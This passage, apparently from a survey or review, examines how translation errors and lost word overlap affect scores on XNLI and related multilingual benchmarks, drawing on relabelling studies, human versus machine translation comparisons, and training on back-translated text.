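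The four extra judgements therefore have no effect on XNLI scores. Since 7% of XNLI's English pairs have no majority label, at least that share of the official labels lacked majority support before anyone translated the pairs. For some other pairs, most people must have agreed on a different label from the writer's, as happened for 5.6% of the relabelled pairs in MultiNLI. A model that predicts the majority label for such a pair is marked wrong in all 15 languages.

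The MultiNLI figures, which Hu and colleagues reproduce, also provide a baseline for the English controls. The majority label, which counts the writer's own vote, matched the writer's label for 92.6% of MultiNLI's relabelled pairs, and individual labels matched it 85.2% of the time. The 90.5% that Agrawal and colleagues found in English is therefore about what ordinary disagreement would produce. The Myanmar study's English figure, 71.25%, is far too low to explain that way. Its annotators probably drew the lines between the labels differently from MultiNLI's workers, so the difference between the two languages is more informative than either figure alone.

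### A model that agrees with the labels more than people do

The Hindi and Urdu results are puzzling because a model matched the inherited labels more often than speakers of those languages did. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2020, on English pairs and tested it on XNLI's human translations. It gave the inherited label for 77.2% of the Hindi pairs and 74.0% of the Urdu pairs, and Artetxe and colleagues obtained almost the same scores on the development set. Hindi and Urdu speakers gave the inherited label for only 66.5% and 60% of the pairs they judged. The speakers saw only a sample, while the model was tested on the whole test set, but sampling error on the human figures is only about 7 points either way. In English, the model and people scored about the same, at 89.3% and 90.5%.

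Agrawal and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the explanations below are inferences, not published findings. Suppose the speakers were right about every pair, and the model gave the correct label on 90% of the pairs whose inherited label they confirmed. To reach its actual scores, the model must also have given the inherited label on about half of the pairs where that label was wrong. Random guessing would give the inherited label on a third of those pairs, and a model that understood the translated sentences should give it much less often.

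One possible explanation is that many of the labels the annotators rejected were correct. Their low agreement with each other in Hindi and Urdu supports this. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 in English but 0.43 in Hindi and 0.37 in Urdu. In most disagreements, one annotator chose neutral and the other did not, often because the hypothesis added a detail that a strict reader would want the premise to state. XLM-R had learned from hundreds of thousands of examples how strict MultiNLI's writers were, whereas the annotators had a three-sentence definition. But garbled sentences would also lower agreement, so the low kappas do not prove that the annotators were wrong.

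Google's translations help limit how much annotator error can explain. Speakers confirmed 80% of the labels on the machine-translated Hindi pairs, 10.5 points fewer than in English. Even if annotator error caused that entire shortfall, adding 10.5 points to the 66.5% for the human translations would give only 77%. To score 77.2%, the model would then have to be right on practically every pair with a correct label. For Urdu, the same adjustment gives 79.5%, well above the model's 74.0%. Annotator error could therefore explain the Urdu puzzle, but it is a strained explanation for the Hindi one unless sampling error has exaggerated the gap.

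The other explanation is that the clues in the hypotheses survived mistranslation. As in the invented Turkish example, a faulty translation can remove the conflict for a careful reader, while a model that reacts to a word such as "never" in the hypothesis still gives the inherited label. The hypothesis-only results suggest that such clues are strong enough to matter. In the four altered pairs that Agrawal and colleagues print, the model did not give the inherited label, but they chose those pairs to illustrate apparent model errors, so the pairs are weak evidence of how often this happens.

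Both explanations probably contribute. To separate them, a larger panel of trained Hindi speakers could relabel the disputed pairs and establish which inherited labels are wrong. If XLM-R gave the inherited label for well over a third of the pairs whose labels the panel rejected, and a hypothesis-only classifier did the same, the surviving clues would be the likely cause.

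## How much accuracy translation errors cost

Relabelling estimates how many labels translation has damaged, but not how far the damage moves a model's score. To measure that, researchers run one model on two translations of the same items and compare the results. A little algebra shows what to expect. Suppose translation makes the inherited label wrong for a share e of the items. If a model gives the inherited label on a share a of the intact items and a share b of the broken ones, the errors lower its score by

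e × (a − b)

When a tenth of the labels are broken, a model that is right on 90% of intact items loses 9 points if it never gives the inherited label on a broken item, and about 6 points if it gives that label a third of the time. The loss is therefore smaller than the share of broken labels. It is also smaller for weaker models, and a model that only guesses loses nothing.

### Four versions of the XNLI test

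Agrawal and colleagues made this comparison in all 14 of XNLI's translated languages. They tested their English-trained XLM-R model on four versions of the same 5,010 items:

- XNLI's human translation
- the human translation, put back into English by machine
- a new machine translation of the English originals
- the new machine translation, put back into English by machine

Their gap measure is accuracy on the last version minus the better of the two scores on human-translated text. The gap is 10.8 points for Urdu (84.8 − 74.0) and 2.0 for Spanish (86.8 − 84.8). They propose using a large gap as a quick warning that the human translations may be faulty. The table gives accuracy in percent, with Google Translate used for the machine translations.

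| Language | Human | Human, back into English | Machine | Machine, back into English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.8 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 2.0 |
| French | 83.5 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 2.9 |
| Hindi | 77.2 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 5.9 |
| Turkish | 79.4 | 75.8 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 6.0 |
| Urdu | 74.0 | 73.6 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 10.8 |
| Swahili | 72.7 | 71.9 | 77.3 | 83.6 | 10.9 |
| Mean of 14 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 4.9 |

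The gap in scores reflects both translation quality and how well the model handles the language. XLM-R scored 77.3% on Google's Swahili translation and 83.6% on the same sentences back in English, presumably because it handles English much better. Comparing human and machine translations into the same language is fairer. The model scores 4.6 points higher on the machine translation in Swahili and 7.8 points higher in Urdu.

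When both versions are translated back into English, the machine's lead grows to 11.7 points for Swahili and 11.2 for Urdu. This comparison probably overstates the machine's advantage, because Google's literal Swahili may be easier for it to translate back than a person's freer Swahili, and translating back can undo some of its original mistakes.

The gap is also an unreliable guide because it changes with the machine translator used. With NLLB, an open translation model that covers about 200 languages, it falls to 6.8 points for Urdu and 6.7 for Swahili, even though the human translations are the same. Machine translation's lead in the target language changes less, to 6.3 points for Urdu and 4.3 for Swahili.

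The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, about the cross-lingual transfer gap. Agrawal and colleagues trained XLM-R on English pairs that a machine had translated into Spanish and back, which made it better at handling translated text. The model scored 89.2% in English and averaged 81.7% on the human translations, a transfer gap of 7.5 points. (The paper gives 7, apparently because its average includes English.) On the back-translated text, it averaged 86.5%, and the gap shrank to 2.7 points.

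But a model that reads only English is not transferring to another language. XLM-R averaged 84.7% on machine translations into the target languages, a transfer gap of 4.5 points. Replacing the human translations with machine translations therefore removes 3 of the 7.5 points. Translating the text back into English removes another 1.8, but only because the model no longer has to read the target language. For Swahili, most of the gap remains when Google does the translating: it is 14.5 points with human translations, 10.3 with machine translations into Swahili, and 3.8 with the text back in English.

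### Other retranslations of XNLI

Upadhyay and Upadhya (2023), in *XNLI 2.0*, retranslated both the training data and the test set with Google. A smaller version of XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, averaged 73.1% on the human-translated test set and 76.6% on the new one. Excluding English, whose test set was unchanged, the average rose by 3.8 points across the other 14 languages, almost the same as the 3.7 that Agrawal and colleagues found with Google. Because this model was trained on the original English, only the change of test set can explain its rise, although the paper credits better training translations.

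Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, examined whether machine-translated tests could replace human-translated ones, which would let researchers test far more languages. They used NLLB to translate four benchmarks, including XNLI. Scores on the machine and human translations differed by 2.6 points on average, and they concluded that machine translation is an acceptable substitute.

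The next table shows how many points XLM-R gained when a machine translation replaced the human one, with the model trained in English and tested in the target language.

| Language | Agrawal and colleagues, Google | Agrawal and colleagues, NLLB | Upadhyay and Upadhya, Google | Choenni and colleagues, NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 7.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 | not tested |
| Hindi | 4.9 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 5 |
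| Swahili | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Turkish | 4.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2 |
| French | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Spanish | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | −5 |
| Chinese | 4.9 | 1.6 (another model) | 4.6 | −5 |

The results for Urdu, Hindi and Swahili agree well across research groups and translators. Agrawal and colleagues found NLLB's Chinese so poor that they used another model for it, which probably explains the loss for Chinese. The loss for Spanish is odd, because Agrawal and colleagues saw a slight gain with an NLLB model of the same size. The loss may come from some detail of how Choenni and colleagues ran the translator.

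Their conclusion holds for broad averages. Across the 13 XNLI languages they compared, XLM-R's gains and losses nearly cancel out, and the mean gain is about half a point. For a single language, however, a five-point change in either direction is as large as many reported differences between models.

The researchers also prompted two generative models, BLOOMz and Aya, whose scores changed by at most 2 points in any language. These models failed to use the "neutral" label, so the researchers merged it with "contradiction" and asked only whether the hypothesis followed. In this version, a translation error that turns a contradiction into a neutral pair does not reduce accuracy.

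### Errors or easier wording?

XLM-R may score higher on machine translations because they contain fewer errors, or because their wording is easier for the model to process. Choenni and colleagues suspect that translationese, which is simpler and more literal, explains the cases where machine translation raised a score. If so, part of the accuracy loss attributed to translation errors occurs because natural prose is harder for the model.

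An experiment by Artetxe and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the advantage. They had people and a machine translate the same NLI items, originally written in Spanish, into English, and models scored 0 to 1 point higher on the machine translations. An advantage of that size could explain the whole difference in Spanish, but not Urdu's 6 to 9 points, unless the advantage is many times larger between less similar languages.

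Familiarity with Google's wording is also unlikely to explain the gain. For each language, Upadhyay and Upadhya fine-tuned a separate model on Google's translation of the training data. If familiarity were the cause, these models should have gained more than the English-trained model from a test that Google had translated. They gained an average of 3.6 points when tested in their own languages, while the English-trained model gained 3.8.

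MLQA, a question-answering benchmark, provides a useful control because its translators saw the sentence containing the answer as they translated each question. Agrawal and colleagues put its Hindi questions through the same steps with NLLB, and the human and machine versions both scored 78.4 after translation back into English. In the same comparison on XNLI, where translators saw each sentence alone, the machine version scored 5.2 points higher. If machine-translated Hindi were simply easier, it should have had some advantage on MLQA too, though perhaps a smaller one, since only the questions were translated.

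The relabelling results support the same conclusion, and they do not depend on how easy the text is for a model to process. They suggest that translation made about 34% of the labels wrong in XNLI's Urdu and 22% in Google's. Using the formula above, with a = 0.89 (XLM-R's accuracy in English) and b = 1/3, the extra 12% would lower accuracy by 6.7 points, and the observed difference is 7.8. For Hindi, the extra 15% would lower it by 8.4 points, more than the 4.9 observed. The samples are too small for these figures to be precise, but errors are frequent enough to explain the differences even if easier wording had no effect. Errors are probably the main cause in Urdu, while wording may matter as much in Spanish and French.

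### When a machine translation is wrong but scores well

A machine translation with a higher score can still be unfaithful. In *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, Wang and Hu (2026) took statements from a commonsense benchmark, reversed each one by adding or removing "not", and machine-translated both versions separately. If the two translations are identical, at least one must be wrong.

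With the larger of two NLLB models, this happened for 113 of 710 pairs in Swahili and 5 of 710 in Spanish. Two other translators produced 63 and 67 identical Swahili pairs. The sentences are not NLI items, and many contain odd strings such as "ham_to_cook", so ordinary sentences probably fare better. XLM-R did better on Swahili XNLI translations from an NLLB model of the same size than on the human translations. The machine translations could still contain many reversed meanings if the human version had more errors or was harder to read.

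Automatic checks can miss such reversals. Wang and Hu tried LaBSE, a program that scores how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are. For 78 of the 113 pairs of opposite English sentences with identical Swahili translations, LaBSE accepted the Swahili as a translation of both. A second check, which translated the Swahili back into English and tested for entailment in both directions, accepted both for only 3 pairs.

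This matters for benchmarks whose builders relied on similarity scores. *IndicXNLI* (2022), a machine translation of XNLI into 11 Indian languages, cites a similarity score of 0.87 between its Hindi and XNLI's human-translated Hindi as evidence of quality. That evidence is doubtful, because speakers rejected so many of XNLI's Hindi labels. Two speakers of each language also gave high ratings to a sample of 100 sentences. But *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022) describes the translations as structurally and semantically incorrect, and its researchers began to correct the test set by hand but had time and money for only part of it.

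### Correcting machine translation in Basque

Heredia and colleagues tested each model on two versions of their Basque XNLI: the raw output of the machine translation system Elia and a corrected version. Every model scored higher on the corrected version.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Corrected | Uncorrected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | English | 81.1% | 75.4% | 5.7 |
| XLM-R base | English | 73.4% | 69.0% | 4.4 |
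| IXAmBERT | English | 72.5% | 67.3% | 5.2 |
| Multilingual BERT | English | 60.1% | 57.9% | 2.2 |
| XLM-R large | machine-translated Basque | 83.8% | 79.9% | 3.9 |
| IXAmBERT | machine-translated Basque | 75.9% | 71.3% | 4.6 |
| Multilingual BERT | machine-translated Basque | 74.8% | 71.3% | 3.5 |
| Latxa | nothing (prompted) | 50.9% | 47.8% | 3.1 |

To find out what the corrections had changed, the researchers read items that their best model had labelled correctly in one version and incorrectly in the other. They describe three common kinds of error in the uncorrected text:

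- Reversed polarity. "No, I live off campus" became "I don't live off campus". Basque uses *ez* for both "no" and "not", so the answer to a question turned into a negation of the verb.
- A wrong auxiliary verb. "I was still scared" became "I am still scared".
- Lost or garbled content. "I like feeling myself" became "I like the vessel myself".

The errors most often turned an entailment or a contradiction into a neutral pair. This is to be expected, because a sentence that has lost part of its content is more likely to lose its connection with the premise than to gain a new one. There was no clear pattern among the items that the model got right only in the uncorrected version, apart from a handful whose English label was already ambiguous.

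If wrong labels alone caused XLM-R large's 5.7-point loss, about 7% of the items would have to be mislabeled, assuming the model never gave the inherited label on those items. If it gave that label a third of the time, the figure would be about 12%. But some of the loss may have nothing to do with labels. Heredia and colleagues also fine-tuned XLM-R base separately on MultiNLI in each of 15 languages, all machine-translated except English. The English-trained model lost 4.4 points on the uncorrected test, while the others lost 2.9 on average. Models trained on clumsy translations seem to handle them better, so perhaps a point or two of the English-trained model's loss comes from unfamiliar wording.

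Such differences can affect rankings. English ranked seventh of the 15 training languages on the corrected test and thirteenth on the uncorrected one, though most of the scores were within two points of each other. The order of the models hardly changed. The paper mentions a change between IXAmBERT and multilingual BERT, but in its table IXAmBERT's lead of 1.1 points shrinks to a tie. The gaps between models changed more. With English training, XLM-R large led multilingual BERT by 21.0 points on the corrected test and 17.5 on the uncorrected one, because the stronger model had more correct answers that translation errors could turn into wrong ones.

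These results seem to contradict those for Hindi and Urdu, where machine translation scored higher than human translation, but the human translations were produced differently. XNLI's translators worked from the English, one sentence at a time, and in some languages made more damaging errors than a recent version of Google Translate. The Basque professionals corrected machine output, and Heredia and colleagues checked samples of their work. The Basque version therefore keeps much of the machine's literal wording but removes many of its errors.

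In both cases, the version with fewer errors of meaning probably scored higher. The Basque experiment is the better guide to how much errors lower accuracy, since its two texts differ in little else. It also shows why "human translation" and "machine translation" are poor labels for quality, which depends on who translated, with what instructions, and into which language.

*Data and Representation for Turkish Natural Language Inference* found very similar scores on human-translated and machine-translated tests. This is weaker evidence about the effect of errors than the Basque experiment, because the human-translated items came from XNLI and the machine-translated ones from MultiNLI. A difference in difficulty between the items could have hidden a difference in translation quality.

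### Errors in the training data

An error in a training pair affects accuracy less directly than an error in a test item, which can make a model lose a point. The faulty training pair is one misleading example among several hundred thousand.

*C-XNLI* (Obadić, Jertec et al., 2023) added Croatian to XNLI, with a human-translated test set and a machine-translated training set. At least three people rated each of 2,000 machine-translated training sentences in Croatian, and 2,000 more in XNLI's German, on a scale from 0 to 100. Average quality was almost the same in both languages, and both had many poor translations. Croatian scored lower on premises, which are about twice as long as hypotheses. The researchers chose sentences to cover the whole range of estimated quality, so the share of poor translations in the sample differs from the true share by an unknown amount.

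Despite these faults, XLM-R base scored higher on the Croatian test after training on the Croatian translations (80.2%) than after training on English (78.0%). Thai was an exception, as training on XNLI's Thai translations lowered accuracy on the Thai test from 71.6% to 67.1%.

Upadhyay and Upadhya's results with new translations suggest that poor translation quality was the cause. When they trained the same kind of model on Google's Thai translation, its accuracy on the human-translated Thai test rose from 70.6% to 76.0%. Across the 14 languages, training on translations instead of English added an average of 2.1 points with XNLI's old translations and 3.7 with Google's. The two groups tuned their models differently, so the 1.6-point difference is only a rough estimate of the gain from better training translations.

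### A regression on other benchmarks

All these comparisons treat a translation as a whole, whereas *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* links errors in individual items to wrong answers on those items. It uses three benchmarks from outside NLI, translated from English by the commercial system DeepL: MMLU (exam questions), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). One Slovene problem had metres where the English had feet, so the calculation no longer gave the expected answer.

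Four language models marked the translation errors, and GPT-5.2 also marked faults in the English originals. The second step matters because an unclear question may be hard in any language. Htet and Dras met the same difficulty in XNLI, where some English sentences defeated even their expert translators. Eight other models then answered the questions in English and in translation, which gave 4,993 answers to translated items. The researchers fitted a logistic regression:

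Pr(correct) = σ(β_T·T + β_S·S + β_E·E + C)

Here T is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error, S is 1 if the English has a fault, and E is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, benchmark and model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the total into a probability.

With these controls, a translation error was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point lower chance of a correct answer, depending on which model had marked the errors. Among items that the model answered correctly in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. Faults in the English text were associated with smaller and less certain drops. GPT-5.2 marked errors in the translations behind 63% of the answers, and these errors were associated with a drop of 6.76 points, so the overall loss is about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.76).

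These are associations, and complicated questions may be both harder to translate and harder to answer in a second language. Controlling for the English answer removes only part of that problem. The error marks are also rough. GPT-5.2 agreed best with professional translators, but its F1 score for finding the words they had marked was only 0.55. T also counts clumsy phrasing along with changes of meaning, so presumably an error that reverses a sentence's meaning lowers accuracy by far more than 8 points and many other errors don't lower it at all.

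The researchers also used the regression to predict each model's score if no translation contained errors. The predicted scores were roughly 1 to 4.6 points higher, but the ranking of the eight models barely changed. The researchers conclude that errors act as a nearly uniform penalty. However, this is largely built into the regression, which uses a single β_T for all models and so could hardly have predicted a very different ranking.

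The Basque scores are more direct evidence on rankings, because Heredia and colleagues tested every model on both versions of the text. The models' order was again almost unchanged, but the loss in accuracy varied from 2.2 to 5.7 points among those fine-tuned on English.

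## Experiments that vary the wording and hold the content fixed

The premise "The doctor parked her car near the station" entails the hypothesis "The doctor parked her car". Suppose two people translate these sentences into Spanish, each seeing only one of them. One writes *doctora* and the other *médica*, and both are correct. A machine then translates the sentences back into English. The premise still has "doctor", but the hypothesis is now "The physician parked her car".

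Before translation, the sentences shared five of their seven distinct words, a lexical overlap of 71%. After translation, they share four of eight, or 50%. The hypothesis now contains a word that the premise lacks, so a model that uses overlap as a sign of entailment is less likely to predict entailment. The meaning is the same and the label is still correct, so this is a translation artifact rather than an error.

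Translation tends to change the wording of a sentence but keep its content. Church (2025), in *Comparable Corpora*, points out that a random walk through bilingual dictionaries starting from "good" will often reach a synonym but rarely an opposite.

### Training on translated text

In their 2020 experiments, Artetxe and colleagues changed the wording of the training data but kept the examples the same. They fine-tuned models on five versions of MultiNLI: the original English, English back-translated through Spanish or Finnish, and machine translations into Spanish or Finnish. Each version had the same number of examples, and a premise that appeared with several hypotheses got the same translation every time, so the translated versions had no extra variety.

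They tested RoBERTa with translate-test, and XLM-R with both translate-test and zero-shot transfer, on XNLI's development set. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs and all 15 languages, including English.

| Training text | RoBERTa, translate-test | XLM-R, translate-test | XLM-R, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 77.7% | 77.9% | 81.0% |
| English, back-translated through Spanish | 81.7% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
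| English, back-translated through Finnish | 82.3% | 81.3% | 83.2% |
| Machine-translated Spanish | – | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Machine-translated Finnish | – | 80.5% | 83.4% |

Training on any of the translated versions gave higher scores than training on the original. The Finnish results are the most surprising, because Finnish is not one of XNLI's languages. XLM-R scored higher on machine-translated English after training on machine-translated Finnish (80.5%) than after training on the original English (77.9%). Switching from original to translated text lowered its accuracy more than switching languages did.

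### A test set first written in Spanish

To check whether translated training data simply produces better models, Artetxe and colleagues built a test set originally written in Spanish. They took premises from five websites (a newspaper, an economics forum, a celebrity magazine, a literature blog and a consumer magazine), and native speakers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. This gave 2,490 pairs, as many as in XNLI's development set. Professional translators and a machine translation system then each translated the whole set into English.

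| Training text | Original Spanish, XLM-R | English by people, XLM-R | English by machine, XLM-R | English by people, RoBERTa | English by machine, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 81.0% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| Back-translated through Spanish | 81.4% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| Back-translated through Finnish | 80.8% | 78.8% | 79.2% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 81.3% | 78.4% | 78.9% | – | – |
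| Machine-translated Finnish | 81.1% | 78.3% | 78.9% | – | – |

Training on translated data changed XLM-R's score on the original Spanish by between −0.2 and +0.4 points, about as much as scores vary between training runs. It raised the score on the English translations of the same pairs in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. These gains are smaller than on XNLI, and the smallest barely exceed the variation between runs, but their consistency is good evidence that the benefit depends on the test being a translation.

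In the first row, XLM-R, trained on English, scored 81.0% in Spanish but only 77.5% after professionals translated the test into English, even though it normally does best in English. Translation errors may account for some of that drop.

Heredia and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in Basque. Training on machine-translated Basque instead of English raised the scores of three multilingual models by an average of 6.9 points on the team's corrected translation, and by 4.9 points on 621 pairs that people had written in Basque. The two smaller models account for the difference between these averages, since XLM-R large gained about the same on both sets (2.7 and 2.6 points). Unlike in Spanish, the training still raised scores on the original text. Models that know little Basque probably benefit from any training in it.

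### Too few entailments

The models' answers give some evidence of what translation changed. Each label is correct for exactly a third of XNLI's pairs, so a model that gives one label much less often than that must be missing it more often than it gives it wrongly. The table shows how often XLM-R gave each label.

| Training text | Test text | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
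| Original English | English | 32.4% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Original English | 14 human translations | 27.0% | 37.8% | 35.2% |
| Back-translated through Finnish | 14 human translations | 33.1% | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 14 human translations | 30.8% | 35.3% | 33.9% |

The model trained on original English predicted the three labels about equally often in English but predicted too few entailments in the other languages. The bias was stronger with translate-test, where RoBERTa predicted "neutral" for 40.7% of the pairs. Artetxe and colleagues attribute this to XNLI's translators handling premises and hypotheses separately, which reduced the word overlap between them. Back-translation reduces overlap in the training pairs in the same way, so a model trained on them learns to predict entailment when the sentences share fewer words.

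Translation errors could also produce extra "neutral" answers, since in Basque they most often turned an entailment or a contradiction into a neutral pair. But if errors were the main cause here, "contradiction" answers should have become rarer too. Their share rose slightly, from 34.4% to 35.2%, which fits the overlap explanation better. This evidence isn't conclusive, because clues to contradiction such as "never" can survive a mistranslation.

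To find out how much the bias cost, Artetxe and colleagues corrected it after training. A model computes a score z for each label y and chooses the label with the highest score. They added a constant b to each label's score, so that the model chose the label with the highest value of

z(y) + b(y)

and they set the constants for each language so that the model gave each label a third of the time. This raised the accuracy of the models trained on original English from 81.0% to 82.4% in zero-shot transfer and from 77.7% to 80.6% in translate-test. The models trained on translated text gained at most half a point.

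The correction therefore recovers 1.4 of the 2.4 points that translated training data had added in zero-shot transfer, and 2.9 of the 4.6 points in translate-test. It uses the known balance of labels in the test itself, which Artetxe and colleagues call "a form of cheating". This is acceptable for diagnosing the problem. For their final results, they set the constants on the development set and measured accuracy on the test set.

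The weak point in this explanation is that the loss of overlap was inferred from how XNLI was made and how the models behaved, without counting shared words. Church goes further, stating that translation lost many of XNLI's crucial overlaps. Heredia and colleagues measured overlap in their Basque translations and found that it was still highest for entailed hypotheses. The pattern therefore survived translation, at least in Basque, though perhaps in a weaker form. Finding out whether it weakened, and by how much, would require comparing the overlap in each translated pair with that in its English original.

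### Better with low overlap, worse with opposites

The English stress tests by Naik and colleagues, described earlier, show what else the models learned from translated text. The table compares models trained on original English with models trained on English that had been translated into Finnish and back.

| Test | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, back-translated | XLM-R, original | XLM-R, machine-translated Finnish |
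|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 72.9% | 56.6% | 78.4% | 64.3% |
| Numbers | 65.7% | 57.2% | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Word overlap | 64.9% | 80.6% | 67.3% | 77.8% |
| Negation | 59.1% | 67.8% | 61.2% | 68.5% |

After training on back-translated text, RoBERTa gained almost 16 points on the word-overlap test, which lowers the overlap between the sentences. This suggests that a model trained on such text relies less on overlap. Scores on the spelling test hardly changed, so the model had not become better at handling every kind of disturbance.

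The 16-point loss on antonyms may have the same origin. In back-translated data, a premise and an entailed hypothesis can differ by a word only because machine translation produced two synonyms. A model trained on such pairs may learn that changing a single word rarely matters, but every such change matters in the antonym test. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments did not examine individual answers. Whatever the cause, the model with the higher XNLI score was worse at telling opposites apart, so its higher score can't be taken as evidence of better inference in general.

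### The conclusions that changed

Artetxe and colleagues argue that researchers had overestimated the cross-lingual transfer gap on XNLI. After training on the original English data, XLM-R scored 90.4% in English and averaged 80.4% in the other 14 languages, a gap of 10.0 points. After training on the Finnish translation of that data, it scored 90.2% in English and averaged 82.9% in the others, a gap of 7.3 points. The test and the model's pretraining were the same in both cases, so at least 2.7 points of the original gap came from something other than weaker ability in the 14 languages.

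These experiments also suggest that most of translate-train's advantage on XNLI comes from training on translated text, whatever the language. Researchers had assumed that it came from training in the language of the test. XLM-R averaged 82.4% on the XNLI test set after training on the Finnish translation alone, the same as an earlier XLM-R model trained on translations into all of XNLI's languages. The two models' training differed in other ways too, so the exact tie means little.

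In a related method, Singh and colleagues put the premise and hypothesis of a training pair in different languages, and they credited the improvement to greater variety in the training data. Artetxe and colleagues doubt this because their own gains came without added variety. A premise and hypothesis in different languages share almost no words, so this method also discourages a model from relying on word overlap.

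Translate-test looked worse than it was because its test text is translated twice. The best earlier translate-test result was 4.6 points below the best result from any method. Training on back-translated text and correcting for label balance together reduced the gap to 0.8 points.

The effect was much smaller in question answering. On MLQA, back-translated training data raised RoBERTa's translate-test score from 61.8 to 62.4 but did not clearly improve zero-shot transfer. MLQA's translators had more context than XNLI's, which probably kept the wording of the question and the text more consistent.

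Artetxe and colleagues note in a footnote that high word overlap in entailed pairs is itself an artifact of the English data, so one could instead say that translation weakens an existing artifact. On this view, a model that loses points on translated pairs was relying on a shortcut, and its English score may be the misleading one. The word-overlap results fit this view well.

Other results suggest that the shortcut added little to the English score. RoBERTa scored 91.4% on XNLI's English pairs after training on text back-translated through Finnish, and 91.2% after training on the original. The back-translated text has less overlap, so the score should have dropped if it depended on the original level of overlap. The shortcut seems to lower scores mainly when the overlap changes between training and testing.

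### Translating both sentences together

If separate translation causes the problem, translating the premise and hypothesis together should reduce it. Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this directly in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*. They trained RoBERTa on original English and used NLLB to translate XNLI's test set into English.

RoBERTa scored 79.9% with the standard NLLB model and 80.8% with a version fine-tuned to produce text more like MultiNLI, which translated one sentence at a time. With a similar version that translated the premise and hypothesis together, it scored 83.8%. Joint translation therefore added 3 points, with no change to RoBERTa or its training data. Some of this gain may come from better translations, because the second sentence can clarify the first.

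Training on a mixture of original and back-translated pairs raised the score with standard NLLB from 79.9% to 85.2%. This larger gain is weaker evidence about wording than the 2020 results, because the extra variety in the mixture may also have helped. The mixture included a back-translation of every training pair through each of XNLI's 14 other languages, which made it 15 times the size of the original training set.

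Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues also propose a way to divide the damage done by machine translation into two parts. Let acc(A, B) be a model's accuracy after training on text A and testing on text B, where o is original English and b is back-translated English. Then

information lost = [ acc(o, o) − acc(b, b) ] / 2

distribution shift = [ acc(b, b) − acc(o, b) ] / 2

The first formula compares training and testing on matching text of each kind, so unfamiliar wording shouldn't affect it. The second measures how much a model's score drops on translated text if it trained only on originals. They divide by two because back-translation involves two translations, which they assume do equal damage.

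For example, *Translation Deserves Better* (2024), a paper on answering questions about images, reports averages over 12 models of 56.91% for acc(o, o), 52.81% for acc(b, b) and 50.37% for acc(o, b). Each translation therefore lowers accuracy by about 2.1 points through information loss and 1.2 points through distribution shift.

Of the six tasks that Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues compared, XNLI had the largest distribution shift. Their other term, "information lost", needs careful interpretation because their definition includes superficial patterns that translation removes. If a model scores lower because a shortcut has disappeared, that drop counts as lost information.

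### Translated training text in other tasks

The image experiments show whether wording matters even without lexical overlap, because a question about an image has no second sentence to share words with. Wording still matters, though the effect is smaller than on XNLI. Human translators put the English test questions into seven languages, and a machine translated them back. On these questions, models trained on back-translated questions averaged 53.1%, compared with 51.8% for models trained on the originals. On the original English test questions, the models trained on back-translated questions scored lower, at 55.1% compared with 56.9%.

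To find out whether translation errors explained the difference, two Korean speakers examined 200 questions that one model answered correctly only after training on back-translated text. More than 60% contained no serious translation error. Because the researchers chose only questions where the training had helped, this is not an estimate for all translated questions.

They also trained a classifier to judge how much each translated question looked like human writing. Training on back-translated text raised accuracy from 48.6% to 52.0% on the half that looked most machine-made, but only from 53.6% to 53.9% on the other half. This is roughly what one would expect if the models were adapting to the style of machine translation.

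*Synergy with Translation Artifacts for Training and Inference in Multilingual Tasks* (Oh, Ko and Yun, 2022) reports the same pattern in product reviews, where the model predicts a star rating. People had written these reviews in each language, so the original test contained no translated text. Training on original reviews gave 62.0% on the original test and 56.2% on a machine translation of it into English. Training on back-translated reviews gave 60.4% and 56.8%. Matching the training text to the test improved both scores, but by only 0.6 points on the translated test. The larger effects on XNLI are easier to explain if changes in the relation between two sentences matter more than the style of either one.

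Dutta Chowdhury, Jalota and colleagues (2022) tried to remove translationese from NLI data in *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts*, and their results support this view. They took a tenth of SNLI's training pairs and translated each sentence separately into German and back. A simple classifier scored 65.6% when trained and tested on the original pairs, and 58.4% when trained and tested on the back-translated ones.

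Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues then tried to repair the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each sentence. They trained a linear classifier to tell translated sentences from original ones, removed the information it had used, and repeated this until the classifier did no better than chance. NLI accuracy on the back-translated test rose to 60.1%, which recovered less than a quarter of the loss. They conclude that translationese includes more than a linear classifier can detect. The recovery was probably also limited because the method treats each sentence separately, so it cannot restore a match between the words of two sentences. Translation errors would also remain.

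The wording of training data also affects larger, instruction-following models. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on Chinese instructions and tested them on CMMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark. They used three kinds of instructions: some written in Chinese, the same instructions translated into English and back, and a different set translated from English. The first two have the same content but different wording.

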